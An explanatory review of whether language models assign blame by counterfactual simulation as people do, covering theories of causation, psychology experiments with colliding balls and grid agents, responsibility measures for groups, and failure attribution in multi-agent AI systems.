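# Whether language models assign blame by simulating what would have happened otherwise, as people do

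## Cause, responsibility and blame

When people judge who is responsible for a bad outcome, they seem to compare what happened with what would have happened had someone acted differently. Statements about what would have happened are called counterfactuals, and psychologists have built mathematical models of how people form and use them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make similar judgments when they read incident reports or search the records of other AI systems for the step that went wrong. It is not yet known whether they make a similar comparison, which matters to anyone who relies on a model to find out why something failed.

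In a constructed case, two agents, A and B, prepare a market report for a client. A copies a sales figure from a company's accounts but writes 84 million instead of 48 million. B is supposed to check every figure against the accounts and correct any mistakes. The report goes out at five o'clock whether or not B has looked at it, and B never opens it. Relying on the figure, the client buys shares and loses $200,000.

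Asking what caused the loss calls for a causal judgment, which is a judgment of how far an event or action brought about an outcome. Asking who is responsible calls for a judgment of how far to attribute the loss to A or to B. Responsibility comes in degrees and applies to good outcomes as well as bad ones. Blame is a further matter, since it is moral criticism of an agent for a bad outcome. In a book on the three notions, the psychologist Shaver treated them as related but distinct. Everyday speech blurs them. We say that a hurricane is "to blame" for a ruined harbor without meaning to criticize the hurricane, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Blame* (2014) points out. In some experiments, too, "blame" just means responsibility for a failure.

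*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes a real case of causal responsibility without legal responsibility. After a five-hour siege in London, three police marksmen shot dead a barrister who had aimed a gun at officers. Their shots caused his death, but the inquest found that they had fired lawfully, in defense of themselves or others, so they were not legally responsible. The same finding leaves little room for blame.

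Blame requires more than causation. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) proposes that an observer first notices that an event violated a norm and that an agent caused it. The observer then weighs the agent's reasons if the agent acted intentionally, or otherwise considers whether the agent should and could have prevented the event. Neither A nor B wanted the client to lose money, so how much blame each deserves depends on what they should and could have done to prevent the loss. Checking was B's job. If B had the accounts and an hour to spare, B may well deserve more blame than A, whose slip put the wrong number in the report. If nobody gave B access to the accounts, B could not have caught the error, and whoever set up the work should be criticised instead.

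Other psychologists doubt that people proceed in this order. In what Malle and colleagues call "blame-early" models, an observer first forms a bad opinion of the agent and then reads causation and intention into the evidence. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, Spellman replies to Malle and colleagues that blame and causal reasoning may adjust to each other over several rounds. If that is right, blame ratings are a poor measure of what people believe about causes.

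### Production and dependence

A's slip and B's missed check are related to the loss in different ways, and theories of causation disagree about which kind of relation makes something a cause. On the production view, a cause generates its effect through a connected process, for instance by transmitting force. A's slip fits this view well, because A types the number, the file carries it, and the client reads it and places an order. On the dependence view, a cause is something without which the effect would not have occurred.

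The two views disagree about whether the missed check caused the loss. On the production view, B's omission caused nothing, because nothing travels from a check that never took place to the client's account. But if B had compared the figures, the client would have read 48 million and kept the money, so on the dependence view the omission is as much a cause of the loss as the typing error.

The philosopher Ned Hall argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* that both views are correct, each about a different concept that we express with the same word. Part of his argument is that principles that seem obvious for production fail for dependence. Two of these are that causes connect to their effects through an unbroken series of intermediate events, and that a cause of a cause is itself a cause. Hall imagines Billy running to stop Suzy from throwing a rock at a window. Billy trips, and Suzy breaks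 the window. The breaking depends on the trip, and the trip depends on Billy's running to stop her. If dependence were causation and a cause of a cause were always a cause, Billy's attempt to stop Suzy would be a cause of the breaking, a conclusion Hall calls "just silly".

Dependence also counts too many things as causes. Hall observes that his typing depends on no meteorite having hit his house, and the client's loss likewise depends on every friend who didn't call with better advice. In practice, people narrow the list by considering who had a duty to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, English and American courts usually impose no liability on someone who fails to prevent a harm, even if the harm depended on that failure. They make exceptions for people who have a special status, undertook the task or created the danger. B had the same causal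 role as the friends and differs from them only in having undertaken the task.

Hall's division has critics. *Antipluralism PSA Draft* (2021) argues that causation is production alone and that dependence, though real, is not a causal notion. Strevens, in *Causal Reality*, accepts many of Hall's observations but holds that there is a single causal reality, which we talk about at two levels. Hall concedes that production seems more central, but he keeps dependence because explanation and decision rely on it and because he sees no other way for an omission to be a cause. We can study fault without resolving this dispute. A judge who traces production will name only A, while one who traces dependence will name both agents. Under either theory, someone who wants to prevent the next loss needs to know about B's check.

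### The "but for" test

Lawyers use a simple test of dependence, under which an action caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred but for the action. A and B both meet this test, and both are pivotal, meaning that either one alone would have changed the outcome by acting differently.

The "but for" test fails in cases of overdetermination, where several causes are each enough to produce the outcome. Suppose a third agent, C, independently sends the client the same wrong figure, and either message would have persuaded the client to buy. If either message had not been sent, the other would still have led to the loss, so by the test neither message caused it, even though the client lost the money because of them. Similarly, the post-mortem after the siege found three wounds that could each have killed the barrister, so he would have died even if any one of the shots had not been fired.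 The test also fails when one cause acts before another can. If one fire burns a house down minutes before a second fire arrives, the first fire alone clearly destroyed the house, but by the test neither did.

One repair is to describe the outcome more precisely. Without the first marksman's shot, the barrister would not have died in exactly the way he did. Lagnado and colleagues object that people rarely care about the exact manner of death, and that a precise enough description makes almost everything a cause of everything else. Some legal theorists instead count an event as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that is sufficient for the harm. When two fires merge, each is then a cause because it completes its own sufficient set. A third repair, which Lagnado and colleagues take from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, keeps the counterfactual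 but evaluates it in an altered situation. If the other two marksmen hold their fire, the remaining shot decides whether the barrister lives, so it counts as a cause. *Responsibility and blame* contains a graded version, in which an agent's share of responsibility shrinks as more such alterations are needed.

Courts hold two culpable people liable when each starts a fire big enough to destroy a house, but they mostly hold neither liable when each fails to do something and either failure was enough for the harm. Hall's distinction between production and dependence makes sense of this difference. Each fire-setter produced the damage even though the other fire would have destroyed the house anyway, whereas an omission is connected to a harm only if the harm depends on it. If a server fault would have kept B's correction from reaching the client, there is little basis for saying that B's neglect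 caused the loss.

A less obvious weakness is that "had B checked" is ambiguous. It could mean comparing every line with the accounts or glancing at the first page, and only the comparison would have saved the money. Courts have faced the same problem in the case of a crewman who drowned when there was no life preserver on board. They had to consider whether, if there had been one, someone would have thrown it in time and close enough for him to reach. Answering such a question requires specifying the alternative and working out what would have followed. Counterfactual simulation does this by changing one thing in a model of the situation and running the model forward to see whether the outcome changes.

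### Agents, trajectories and judges

Suppose now that A and B are AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a search, a calculation or a message to another agent. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the text from which the model writes its next action. The agent's trajectory is the step-by-step record of actions, messages and observations.

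*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced automated failure attribution, the task of identifying the agent or step responsible for a failed run, as a research problem. Its benchmark, Who&When, consists of annotated failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. "Responsible" here is closer to "caused the failure" than to "deserves blame", since developers want to know which part to fix. An attribution often counts as correct if the failure depended on the named agent or step. *ReCast* (2026) describes a later benchmark whose makers planted errors in successful runs and kept only the errors that made those runs fail, so that each failed run has a known decisive error.

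Developers often assign attribution to a judge, a language model that assesses a finished record. An overseer, by contrast, watches another agent at work and can step in. The trajectory of A and B includes A's wrong figure in a message, but it has no entry for B's check because B never made one. To identify that omission, the judge needs to consider what B was supposed to do and what would have happened if B had done it, neither of which the record supplies.

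### Three claims about simulation

The claim that a language model assigns blame by simulation could mean three things. The weakest is that the language model's verdicts match people's. A stronger claim is that its verdicts vary with the same factors as a simulation model predicts. The strongest is that something inside the language model represents the alternative course of events and its consequences, and that the verdict depends on that representation.

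Agreement is the easiest to test, because researchers can give people and models the same cases and correlate the answers. But people and models can agree closely while using quite different methods, because production and dependence usually coincide. Whoever did most to bring something about is often also the one who could have changed it. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, by Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, gives an example from GPT-4, now an old model. When two contestants succeeded in lifting a box, GPT-4's credit ratings correlated with people's at .90, where 1 would be a perfect match. Across both successes and failures, though, the best predictor of GPT-4's answers was the force each contestant had exerted, a measure of production, while people's answers followed how hard the contestants had tried and how hard they could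 have tried.

Evidence about the pattern has to come from cases that separate the factors, such as pairs in which the same things happen but what would have happened otherwise differs. In one version of the report case, B's check would have saved the money. In another, the check would have come too late, because the client had irrevocably ordered the shares that morning after a telephone call from A. If the judge does not assign B less responsibility in the second version, the judge is not tracking the alternative. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) reports this kind of test in people, using animations of colliding balls. Participants made different causal judgments about identical collisions when the alternatives differed, as Gerstenberg's counterfactual simulation model predicts.

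Even if a language model's verdicts always varied with what would have happened otherwise, this would not show that the model simulates the alternative. Gerstenberg notes that written vignettes often state what would have happened. A reader can then adjust the verdict without simulating anything, and a language model could do so if it had learned that phrases like "too late" go with milder judgments. Eye-tracking studies provide more direct evidence in people. Participants judging whether one ball caused another to go through a gate looked toward the path the second ball would have taken on its own, and they did so much less when asked only about the outcome. Comparable evidence for a language model would have to come from its internal activity. Researchers would need to find a representation of the alternative outcome, alter it, and observe the verdict change accordingly.

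A written explanation establishes none of the three claims, however many counterfactuals it contains. A judge may write that B is at fault because a check would have caught the error. We cannot tell from this sentence whether people would agree, or whether the verdict would have changed had the check been useless. The sentence is also weak evidence of how the judge reached the verdict. Malle and colleagues stress that people who blame someone publicly have to offer grounds, typically that the person could or should have prevented the harm. Human writing therefore contains many such sentences, and a model trained on it can produce them after reaching its verdict in some other way. Reasoning that the model writes before the verdict is more likely to show the process, since the comparison might take place in the text itself. Testing this would require editing the reasoning and checking whether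 the verdict changes to match.

Whether a verdict is correct is a separate question from whether it was reached by simulation. The jury at the London inquest criticized the police for not considering whether to let the barrister's wife speak to him, but decided that this had not contributed to his death. His family and friends believed that it had. Both sides presumably imagined the same telephone call and disagreed about how it would have ended. A language model could likewise simulate B's check and get the result wrong, or name the right agent without simulating anything.

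## How people simulate alternatives when they judge causes

A person needs some idea of how the people involved in a siege would have reacted to a telephone call to imagine how the call would have ended it. The counterfactual simulation model is a theory of how people use such knowledge when they judge causes. Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021) develop the theory for billiard balls in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*. For billiard balls, people need a rough grasp of physics, and researchers can compute what would have happened.

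### The model step by step

Suppose a cue ball hits a target ball, which then rolls through a gate. According to the model, an observer judges whether the cue ball caused this by using a mental model of the scene, which can represent what happened and also generate other courses of events. The researchers approximate this mental model with a physics engine, the kind of software that moves objects in video games. The observer removes the cue ball from the mental model, leaves everything else in place, and runs the scene forward to see where the target ball ends up.

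People can't predict a ball's path exactly, so the simulation is noisy. From the moment when the balls would have collided, the program nudges the target ball's direction at random at every time step. Repeated runs therefore end in different places. The judgment follows the share of runs in which the outcome differs from what actually happened:

P(e′ ≠ e | S, remove(C))

Here C is the candidate cause, S is everything that actually happened, e is the actual outcome and e′ is the outcome in a simulation without C.

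Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the target ball misses the gate in 80 of 100 simulated runs without the cue ball. The probability that the outcome would have differed is 0.8, so the observer should mostly agree that the cue ball caused the target ball to go through. If the target ball had been heading almost straight for the gate anyway, it might miss in only 10 of 100 runs. The probability would then be 0.1, and the observer should give the cue ball little credit. If the target ball had actually missed, the observer would judge whether the cue ball prevented it from going through, and would count the runs in which it goes through. People need not run nearly that many simulations. Gerstenberg illustrates the idea with four, three of which end in a miss, for a probability of 75%.

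For an omission, the observer adds the missing event instead of removing one. To judge whether a ball went through the gate because another ball failed to hit it, the observer simulates the hit. In the market report case, the observer would imagine that B did the check and work out whether the right figure would have reached the client.

### Experiments with two balls

In a preliminary study, 41 people watched 18 clips of two balls colliding and rated whether the target ball would have gone through a gate if the other ball had not been there. Another 41 people rated whether the other ball had caused the target ball to go through or prevented it from doing so. The two sets of average ratings correlated at .96. However, the collisions differed from clip to clip, so people who considered only what actually happened might have produced the same pattern.

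The next experiment, with 82 people, included pairs of clips in which the balls moved in exactly the same way. In some pairs, the only difference was the position of a brick, which would have blocked the target ball's original path to the gate in one clip but not in the other. Other pairs differed in whether a teleport that could carry the target ball to the gate was on or off. People's causal judgments differed sharply within these pairs. A theory based only on the balls' actual movements can't explain this. Whether the ball went through the middle of the gate or only just went in had little or no effect on people's judgments.

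Adding noise to the simulations also improved their predictions of people's beliefs about what would have happened. The correlation was .96 with noise, compared with .86 for simulations without noise, which can only give a definite yes or no.

Each participant in this experiment made both causal and counterfactual judgments, and the order affected how closely the two matched. The ratings correlated at .99 when the counterfactual questions came first and at .92 when the causal questions came first. People who started with the causal questions gave the cue ball somewhat more credit when the target ball would have gone in anyway. This may be because the counterfactual questions came with feedback, a replay of each clip without the cue ball, so people who had already answered them knew more about the alternatives. Or those questions may have drawn attention to whether the collision changed the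 outcome and away from how the ball got there. Either way, the .92 correlation is the better guide to what people do without prompting.

### Several candidate causes

Like the "but for" test, removing one ball at a time fails when an outcome is overdetermined. If two balls hit the target together and either would have knocked it in alone, removing one changes nothing about whether the target goes in, yet people hold both responsible. Gerstenberg and colleagues therefore call a ball that passes the removal test a "whether-cause" and add other tests. A ball is a "how-cause" if a slight shift in its starting position would have changed exactly where or when the target ball arrived. It is a "sufficient-cause" if it would have determined the outcome with the other candidates removed. A ball whose removal would have changed nothing, not even the timing, gets only a baseline rating.

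To test this version, the researchers showed 41 people 32 clips with three balls and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how responsible each of two balls was for the target ball going through the gate or missing it. Ratings were very similar in a replication that asked about causing and preventing instead. The researchers estimated how much each test contributed to the ratings. The baseline was about 11 points, and being a whether-cause added 29, a how-cause 25 and a sufficient-cause 32. The table applies these weights to some cases, treating each test as passed or failed. The full model uses probabilities, so its predictions differ somewhat.

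| Case | Ball | Whether | How | Sufficient | Approximate rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ball hits another, which hits the target | First ball | Yes | Yes | Yes | 97 |
| One ball hits another, which hits the target | Middle ball | No | Yes | No | 36 |
| Two balls hit the target, and both are needed | Either ball | Yes | Yes | No | 65 |
| Two balls hit the target, and either is enough | Either ball | No | Yes | Yes | 68 |
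| One ball knocks away another that would have blocked the target | Ball that clears the way | Yes | No | No | 40 |
| One ball hits the target just before another would have | Earlier ball | No | Yes | Yes | 68 |

The whether test captures dependence, and the how test captures much of what philosophers mean by production. Hall treats these as two concepts of causation, whereas Gerstenberg and colleagues derive both from changes to a single mental model. People differ in how much weight they give each test. When one ball cleared the way for the target without touching it, some participants rated it near zero and others rated it high.

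The whether test alone correlated with average ratings at .61. Adding the how test raised the correlation to .82, and adding sufficiency raised it to .87. A rival model with ten features of the actual events, such as speed, contact and transfer of force, reached .77. Its most important feature by far was transfer of force, which matched the how test exactly in these clips. Evidence of simulation therefore has to come from the whether and sufficiency tests, because a person can see that one ball pushed another without imagining anything.

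The model fails on the case in the last row of the table. Almost everyone rated the earlier ball close to the maximum and the later ball zero. The model gives the earlier ball a lower rating than people did because the target would have gone in without it. In his 2024 review, Gerstenberg still describes such cases as a challenge for future work.

### Looking at the path not taken

Ratings don't show how people reached their judgments, so Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *Eye-tracking causality*, looked for signs of simulation in people's eye movements. They recruited 40 people in three groups and analyzed the ten in each group with the most complete eye data. Every group watched the same 18 clips of two colliding balls. One group judged whether the target ball would have gone through a gate if the other ball had not been there. A second group judged whether the other ball had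 caused the target ball to go through the gate or prevented it from doing so, a question that did not mention alternatives. A control group judged only what had happened, for example whether the target ball had gone through the middle of the gate.

The researchers counted the rapid eye movements that landed near the path the target ball would have taken without the collision. They excluded any made after the collision, because the other ball might then be rolling through the same area. The movements they counted made up 22% of eye movements in the counterfactual group, 23% in the causal group and 6% in the control group.

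All three groups saw the same motion, but only the people asked a causal or counterfactual question often looked along the path the ball would otherwise have taken. This suggests that they were not just looking ahead, as people might with any moving ball. The control is not perfect, since its members could answer by waiting to see where the ball ended up. A stricter control would give people a reason to predict the ball's path without asking them about causes.

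People in the causal group looked more often along the path the ball would otherwise have taken when it was unclear whether the ball would have gone in. The model also predicted people's judgments better the more often they looked there (a correlation of .79), but the correlation is based on only ten people.

One objection is that there was nothing counterfactual to simulate before the collision. The target ball was still on its original path, so participants who looked ahead may have been making an ordinary prediction. Gerstenberg and colleagues reply that participants knew what they would have to judge and could most easily work out the alternative while the ball was still moving. They could then compare it with what happened.

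Krasich, O'Neill and De Brigard (2022), in *Eye-tracking mental simulation during retrospective causal reasoning*, avoided the problem by measuring eye movements after the event. Their 41 participants played a game as either shooter or goalkeeper, chose to move left or right, and watched the result. The screen then went blank, and a prompt told them to remember what had happened, to imagine having moved the other way, or to think about how their move had caused the outcome. When shooters thought about causes, they looked more at where the objects would have gone than they did when remembering. They also kept looking at where the objects had gone, as they would if they were comparing the two. The results for goalkeepers were unclear, and Krasich and colleagues suspect the study had too little statistical power.

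Because the screen was blank, ordinary prediction can't explain where people looked. But this study is weaker evidence that people simulate alternatives spontaneously, because everyone had been told on other trials to imagine the alternative, and the instructions encouraged mental images throughout. Neither study tested whether people's judgments change when they can't look at the alternative path, so the looks may accompany the judgment without determining it.

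### From balls to people

What a person would have done if someone else had been absent depends on what the person wanted and what options were open, so physics alone can't predict it. *A computational model of responsibility judgments from counterfactual simulations and intention inferences* (Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, 2023) replaces the physics engine with a planner, a program that chooses actions to reach a goal efficiently. In the paper's animations, a red agent has ten steps to reach a star on a grid with walls and boxes. A blue agent, the only one that can move boxes, tries to help or hinder red. To estimate blue's causal role, the model removes blue and runs red's planner 1,000 times, with a 10% chance at each step that red stalls. If red reached the star with blue present but fails in 700 of the runs without blue, the probability that blue made the difference is 0.7.

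The model also uses the planner to infer what blue intended. Suppose a helper would pull a certain box aside with probability 0.6 and a hinderer with probability 0.1. An observer who starts out thinking help and hindrance equally likely, and then sees blue pull the box aside, should put the probability that blue is helping at 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.86. The model updates this estimate as blue acts. It predicts responsibility as a weighted sum of the intention and the causal role.

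In the first experiment, four groups of 50 people watched 24 animations. Each group judged one thing: whether the red agent would have succeeded without the blue agent, what blue intended, how much effort blue made, or how responsible blue was for the outcome. A second experiment, also with 200 people and 24 animations, included red agents that anticipated what blue would do.

Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, extended the planner and ran new experiments. The first had 200 participants and 30 animations, and the second had 150 and 24. In the second, blue could also deceive red. In one animation, blue picks up a box as if to help, then leaves it where it was, so red has to turn back and runs out of time. Blue hinders red here only by changing what red expects.

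The table shows how well different combinations of factors predicted average ratings of blue's responsibility. The visible features are the outcome, the number of steps each agent took and how far the boxes moved.

| Predictors of responsibility | 2023, simple agents | 2023, some anticipating agents | 2026, simple agents | 2026, anticipating agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual and intention | .94 | .95 | .93 | .92 |
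| Intention alone | .84 | .87 | .90 | .83 |
| Counterfactual alone | .82 | .81 | .68 | .86 |
| Counterfactual and effort | .82 | not tested | .74 | not tested |
| Visible features | .48 | .45 | .65 | .50 |

Individual animations show that people consider both causal role and intention when they judge responsibility. In one 2023 animation, blue pushed a box into red's way although another box was already blocking the star. People thought red would probably have failed anyway, but they still held blue very responsible because blue seemed to intend the failure. In two other animations, people saw similar helpful intentions and similar effort, but they held blue less responsible for the success in the one where red could have reached the star without help, through a gap in the wall.

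Intention may matter partly for causal reasons. Gerstenberg points out that someone who intends an outcome would usually have adapted if things had gone differently. An intended outcome therefore depends less on the exact circumstances than it would if the same person had caused it by accident.

The proportion in which people combine the two factors varies. In the first 2026 experiment, intention had a weight of .69 and the counterfactual .25, but with anticipating agents the counterfactual had the larger weight, .55 against .38. The combined model best described 30 of the 50 people who rated responsibility in the first experiment, but only 14 of the 50 in the second. A single factor better described the other 36. The combined model's good fit to average ratings may therefore come partly from averaging over people who judge differently.

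In a third experiment, 100 people rated red's responsibility as well as blue's. Red failed in the second of two rounds, and half the participants had also seen the first, in which blue had helped or hindered. They gave red an average responsibility of 72.7 out of 100, compared with 44.0 from the other half. To predict these ratings, Wu and colleagues changed red's beliefs instead of removing an agent. They simulated what red would have done if it had learned properly from the first round, and the predictions correlated with the ratings at .79.

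### Simulation or shortcuts

A good fit doesn't prove that people simulated anything. For the correlations in the table above, the researchers predicted one group's responsibility ratings from other groups' ratings of intentions and alternatives. The results show that responsibility ratings follow what people believe about the alternative, however they arrived at that belief. Comparing those beliefs with the planner's predictions tests simulation more directly. The predictions correlated with people's counterfactual judgments at .95 in the simple animations of 2023, but at .80 in the second experiment. Even a perfect correlation would leave other explanations open, because someone could estimate red's chances by noticing a gap in the wall, without imagining red walking through it.

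People have most reason to use such shortcuts when simulation is hard. With three balls instead of two, the simulations needed about twice as much noise to match people's counterfactual judgments, and the correlation fell from .96 to .86. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that people may rely more on how an outcome came about when they can't easily tell whether it would have happened anyway.

The researchers' main reply is that models built on visible features predict people's judgments less well. This counts against those particular models, but the researchers chose the features and simply added them up. None of the features recorded whether red had another open route to the star, which a person can often see at a glance. The pairs of identical collisions are stronger evidence, because any shortcut that explains them must use the brick or the teleport, which affect only what would have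 happened otherwise. There is therefore good evidence that people use information about the alternative. It is less certain that they get it by running events forward in their minds, and the eye movements are the best evidence that they sometimes do.

It is also unclear which alternative people consider. For colliding balls, the obvious alternative is to remove one, but an observer judging a person might imagine that the person was absent, had a different intention or belief, or was replaced by someone else. Norms also affect which of these comes to mind. Wu and colleagues removed the blue agent to explain judgments about the blue agent, and changed the red agent's beliefs to explain judgments about the red agent. This flexibility lets the theory cover many kinds of judgment but makes it harder to refute unless researchers specify the alternative in advance. Wu and colleagues preregistered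 their experiments, but they still regard how people choose an alternative as an open question.

The experiments involve a few objects or agents over a short time. For more complicated events, Gerstenberg proposes that people simulate more abstractly. An investigator who can't picture every movement in a factory may still be able to work out whether closing a valve would have stopped a leak. None of these experiments tests whether people do this, or how they decide which details to leave out.

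## Responsibility shared among several agents

Overdetermination is common in groups. If a committee elects a candidate by 11 votes to 0, no single vote was needed, but in a 6 to 5 win, any of the six supporters could have changed the result alone. Each of the six seems more responsible than each of the eleven, and a theory of shared responsibility should include a way to measure the difference.

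### Counting changes

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern propose a measure in *Responsibility and blame*. If an agent is a cause of an outcome, the agent's degree of responsibility is

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make the agent pivotal. An agent who is not a cause has a responsibility of 0. In the 6 to 5 vote, N is 0 because each supporter is already pivotal, so each has a responsibility of 1. In the 11 to 0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before one more switch could change the winner. N is therefore 5, and each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

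The measure also applies to the overdetermined version of the market report case, in which C independently sends the client the same wrong figure. Correcting A's figure would have saved the money only if C had also sent the right one. That one change would make A pivotal, so A's responsibility is 1/2. By the same reasoning, C's responsibility is 1/2, and so is B's for the missed check. In the London siege, N is 2 for each marksman, so each gets 1/3. As Lagnado and colleagues point out, the barrister gets 1, since nobody would have fired if he had not aimed at the police.

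Unlike methods such as Shapley values, this measure does not divide a fixed total among the contributors. Each of the six supporters in the close vote has a responsibility of 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) adds that degrees of responsibility do not behave like probabilities, even though they also lie between 0 and 1.

How much responsibility each agent gets depends on which events the analyst includes in the causal model. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If the model includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, Suzy and Billy each get 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy gets 1 and Billy gets 0. The second result matches how people rated a ball that reached its target just before another would have. But Suzy gets 1 only if the analyst allows a strange possibility, in which she doesn't throw and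 Billy's perfectly accurate rock still misses. If the analyst rules that out, Suzy gets 1/2 again.

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's "degree of blame" as the responsibility the agent could expect to bear, given what the agent knew before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, only one rifle holds live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. The definition ignores the marksmen's intentions and what else they could have done, so a degree of blame alone doesn't amount to moral criticism.

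### Substitutes and complements

In an early test, people played in teams of four, and each player estimated how many triangles a figure contained. The measure predicted their responsibility ratings better than a simple test of whether each player was pivotal. But the ratings also fell as more players shared in the result, and people would produce the same pattern if they simply divided a fixed amount of blame among everyone who failed.

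In *Finding fault*, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) separated these explanations by giving team members different roles. In their first experiment, students read about a team of four chefs who lost a cooking contest. To win, the team needed a good main course, a good dessert and at least one good starter out of two. The two starter chefs were substitutes, because only one had to succeed. A starter chef and the main-course chef were complements, because the team needed both courses. Two further experiments used a computer game in which players had to click on a moving dot. In the table, blame means how responsible people held one player for the team's failure.

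| Experiment | Scale | All four fail | Only a substitute succeeds | Only a complement succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking contest, 83 people | 7 points | 5.55 | 4.46 | 5.43 |
| Clicking game, 61 people | 0 to 10 | 5.75 | 3.69 | 6.00 |
| Clicking game with new team rules, 40 people | 0 to 20 | 13.00 | 8.13 | 12.08 |

In the last two columns, people blamed the player less when a substitute had succeeded, as the measure predicts. Dividing blame equally would give the same rating in both columns, because three players fail in each. A starter chef's predicted responsibility is 1/3 when everyone fails, 1/4 when the other starter succeeds and 1/2 when the main course succeeds.

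However, the predicted increase from 1/3 to 1/2 did not appear. In all three experiments, the player was blamed about as much when a complement succeeded as when everyone failed. Blame rose only when enough complements succeeded to make the player pivotal, a case included in the second experiment (6.95, compared with 5.75).

The measure also fails to distinguish between the chefs when all four fail. Each is two changes away from being pivotal, so each should get 1/3, but people blamed the main-course and dessert chefs more than the starter chefs. Zultan and colleagues suggest that people are sensitive to the number of ways in which someone could have become pivotal. A starter chef becomes pivotal in only one way, if the main course and dessert both succeed. The dessert chef becomes pivotal if the main course succeeds along with either starter, which makes two ways. They therefore replace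 N with

N = 1 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …)

where each n is the number of changes along one route to being pivotal. The dessert chef has two routes of two changes each, so N is 1 and responsibility rises to 1/2. In the market report case, C would have been pivotal if A had typed the right figure or if B had checked it. With two routes of one change each, C's responsibility rises from 1/2 to 2/3, while A and B stay at 1/2.

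The third experiment tested this revision. The team could win only if one player, the anchor, succeeded along with either a soloist or both members of a pair. When everyone failed, the anchor and the soloist were each one change away from being pivotal, but the anchor would also have been pivotal after two changes, if both members of the pair had succeeded. As the revised measure predicts, people blamed the anchor (19.25) more than the soloist (15.35). The soloist's blame fell to 11.87 when one member of the pair succeeded, which neither version predicts.

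### Importance before and after the event

One pivotal player can seem more responsible than another. Suppose someone attacks a stranger and any one onlooker could stop it. If nobody helps, every onlooker is pivotal, and the measure gives each a responsibility of 1 whether there is one or ten. But most people would hold a lone onlooker more responsible than each of the ten. Lagnado and colleagues explain this by distinguishing pivotality (how close a contribution came to making the difference) from criticality (how important people expect the contribution to be before anyone acts). The lone onlooker is more critical because the victim's safety depends on that person alone.

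Forty people rated how critical one player was to various teams in the clicking game. A simple rule predicted their average ratings with a correlation of .97. The rule gives a player 1 if the team can't win without that player, and 1/k if any one of k players would be enough. The chance that a player would turn out to be pivotal was a worse predictor, with a correlation of .62. If each player is equally likely to succeed or fail, that chance is the same whether the team needs everyone or just one person, but people gave very different ratings of how critical the player was in those two cases.

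The same participants then saw results and rated how responsible the player was. In one comparison, all four members of a team failed. When the team needed only one success, each player was pivotal, so the measure gives 1. When the team needed all four, three other players would have had to succeed before any one player became pivotal, so the measure gives 1/4. People rated the player as more responsible when all four had to succeed, the opposite of the prediction.

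Pivotality affects responsibility ratings even when criticality is constant. With the team rules fixed, the player's average rating was 48 out of 100 when two changes from being pivotal, 58 when one change away, and 82 or 90 in two cases where the player was pivotal. Criticality also affects ratings: of two players who were both two changes away, the less critical one got 31 and the more critical one 54. A weighted combination of the two factors correlated with ratings at .90, compared with .77 for pivotality alone and .67 for criticality alone.

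The combination still doesn't explain some differences. People gave one pivotal player a responsibility rating of 84 and another, equally critical, a rating of 95. It would have taken one change to make the first player no longer pivotal and three to do the same for the second. Lagnado and colleagues suggest that responsibility also depends on how secure a player's pivotal position is.

Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan (2023) revised the earlier account of criticality in *Making a positive difference*. They varied players' abilities as well as the team rules and found that people judge how critical someone is by the credit that person can expect if the group succeeds, disregarding the possibility of failure.

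In the market report case, B is highly critical because B is the only checker. If four others had the same job, B would be less critical. People would then probably hold B less responsible, even if all five neglected the check and any one of them could have saved the money by doing it.

### Who else could have done it

Two people can be equally critical and equally pivotal, yet one may be much harder to replace. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, study this with a fictional village where building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. Their model estimates how responsible the carpenter is by simulating what would have happened if the carpenter had declined. The village asks the other carpenters one at a time, and carpenter i says yes with probability pᵢ. The chance of finding a replacement is

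replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If three other carpenters each have a 0.75 probability of agreeing, replaceability is 1 − 0.25³, or about 0.98. If each has a 0.25 probability of agreeing, it is about 0.58. The model predicts less responsibility when replaceability is higher.

Each of the three experiments had 100 participants. Half judged the craftspeople, and the other half judged gears in a machine that needed one working gear of each color. The ship or machine was always a success, and all the contributors played an equal part.

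| Experiment | What varied | Correlation, craftspeople | Correlation, gears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of possible replacements | .99 | .96 |
| 2 | Number of replacements and how available each was | .91 | .92 |
| 3 | As in experiment 2, plus how available the actual contributor had been | .92 | .98 |

The first experiment is a weak test despite its high correlations. The number of replacements ranged only from zero to three, and the researchers chose the value of p that best fitted the ratings. People could also have followed the simpler rule that responsibility falls as the group gets bigger.

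The second experiment tested that rule by making some replacements busy and some gears brittle. A contributor with four readily available replacements received an average rating of 63.3 out of 100, compared with 69.5 when all four were unlikely to be available. For craftspeople, a version of the model that used only the number of replacements reached a correlation of .78, compared with .91 for the full model. For gears, both versions reached .92, although the full version did somewhat better on a stricter statistical comparison. People seem to consider whether a replacement would have worked, but the effect is small. A model in which replacements make no difference fit the responses of about a third of the participants.

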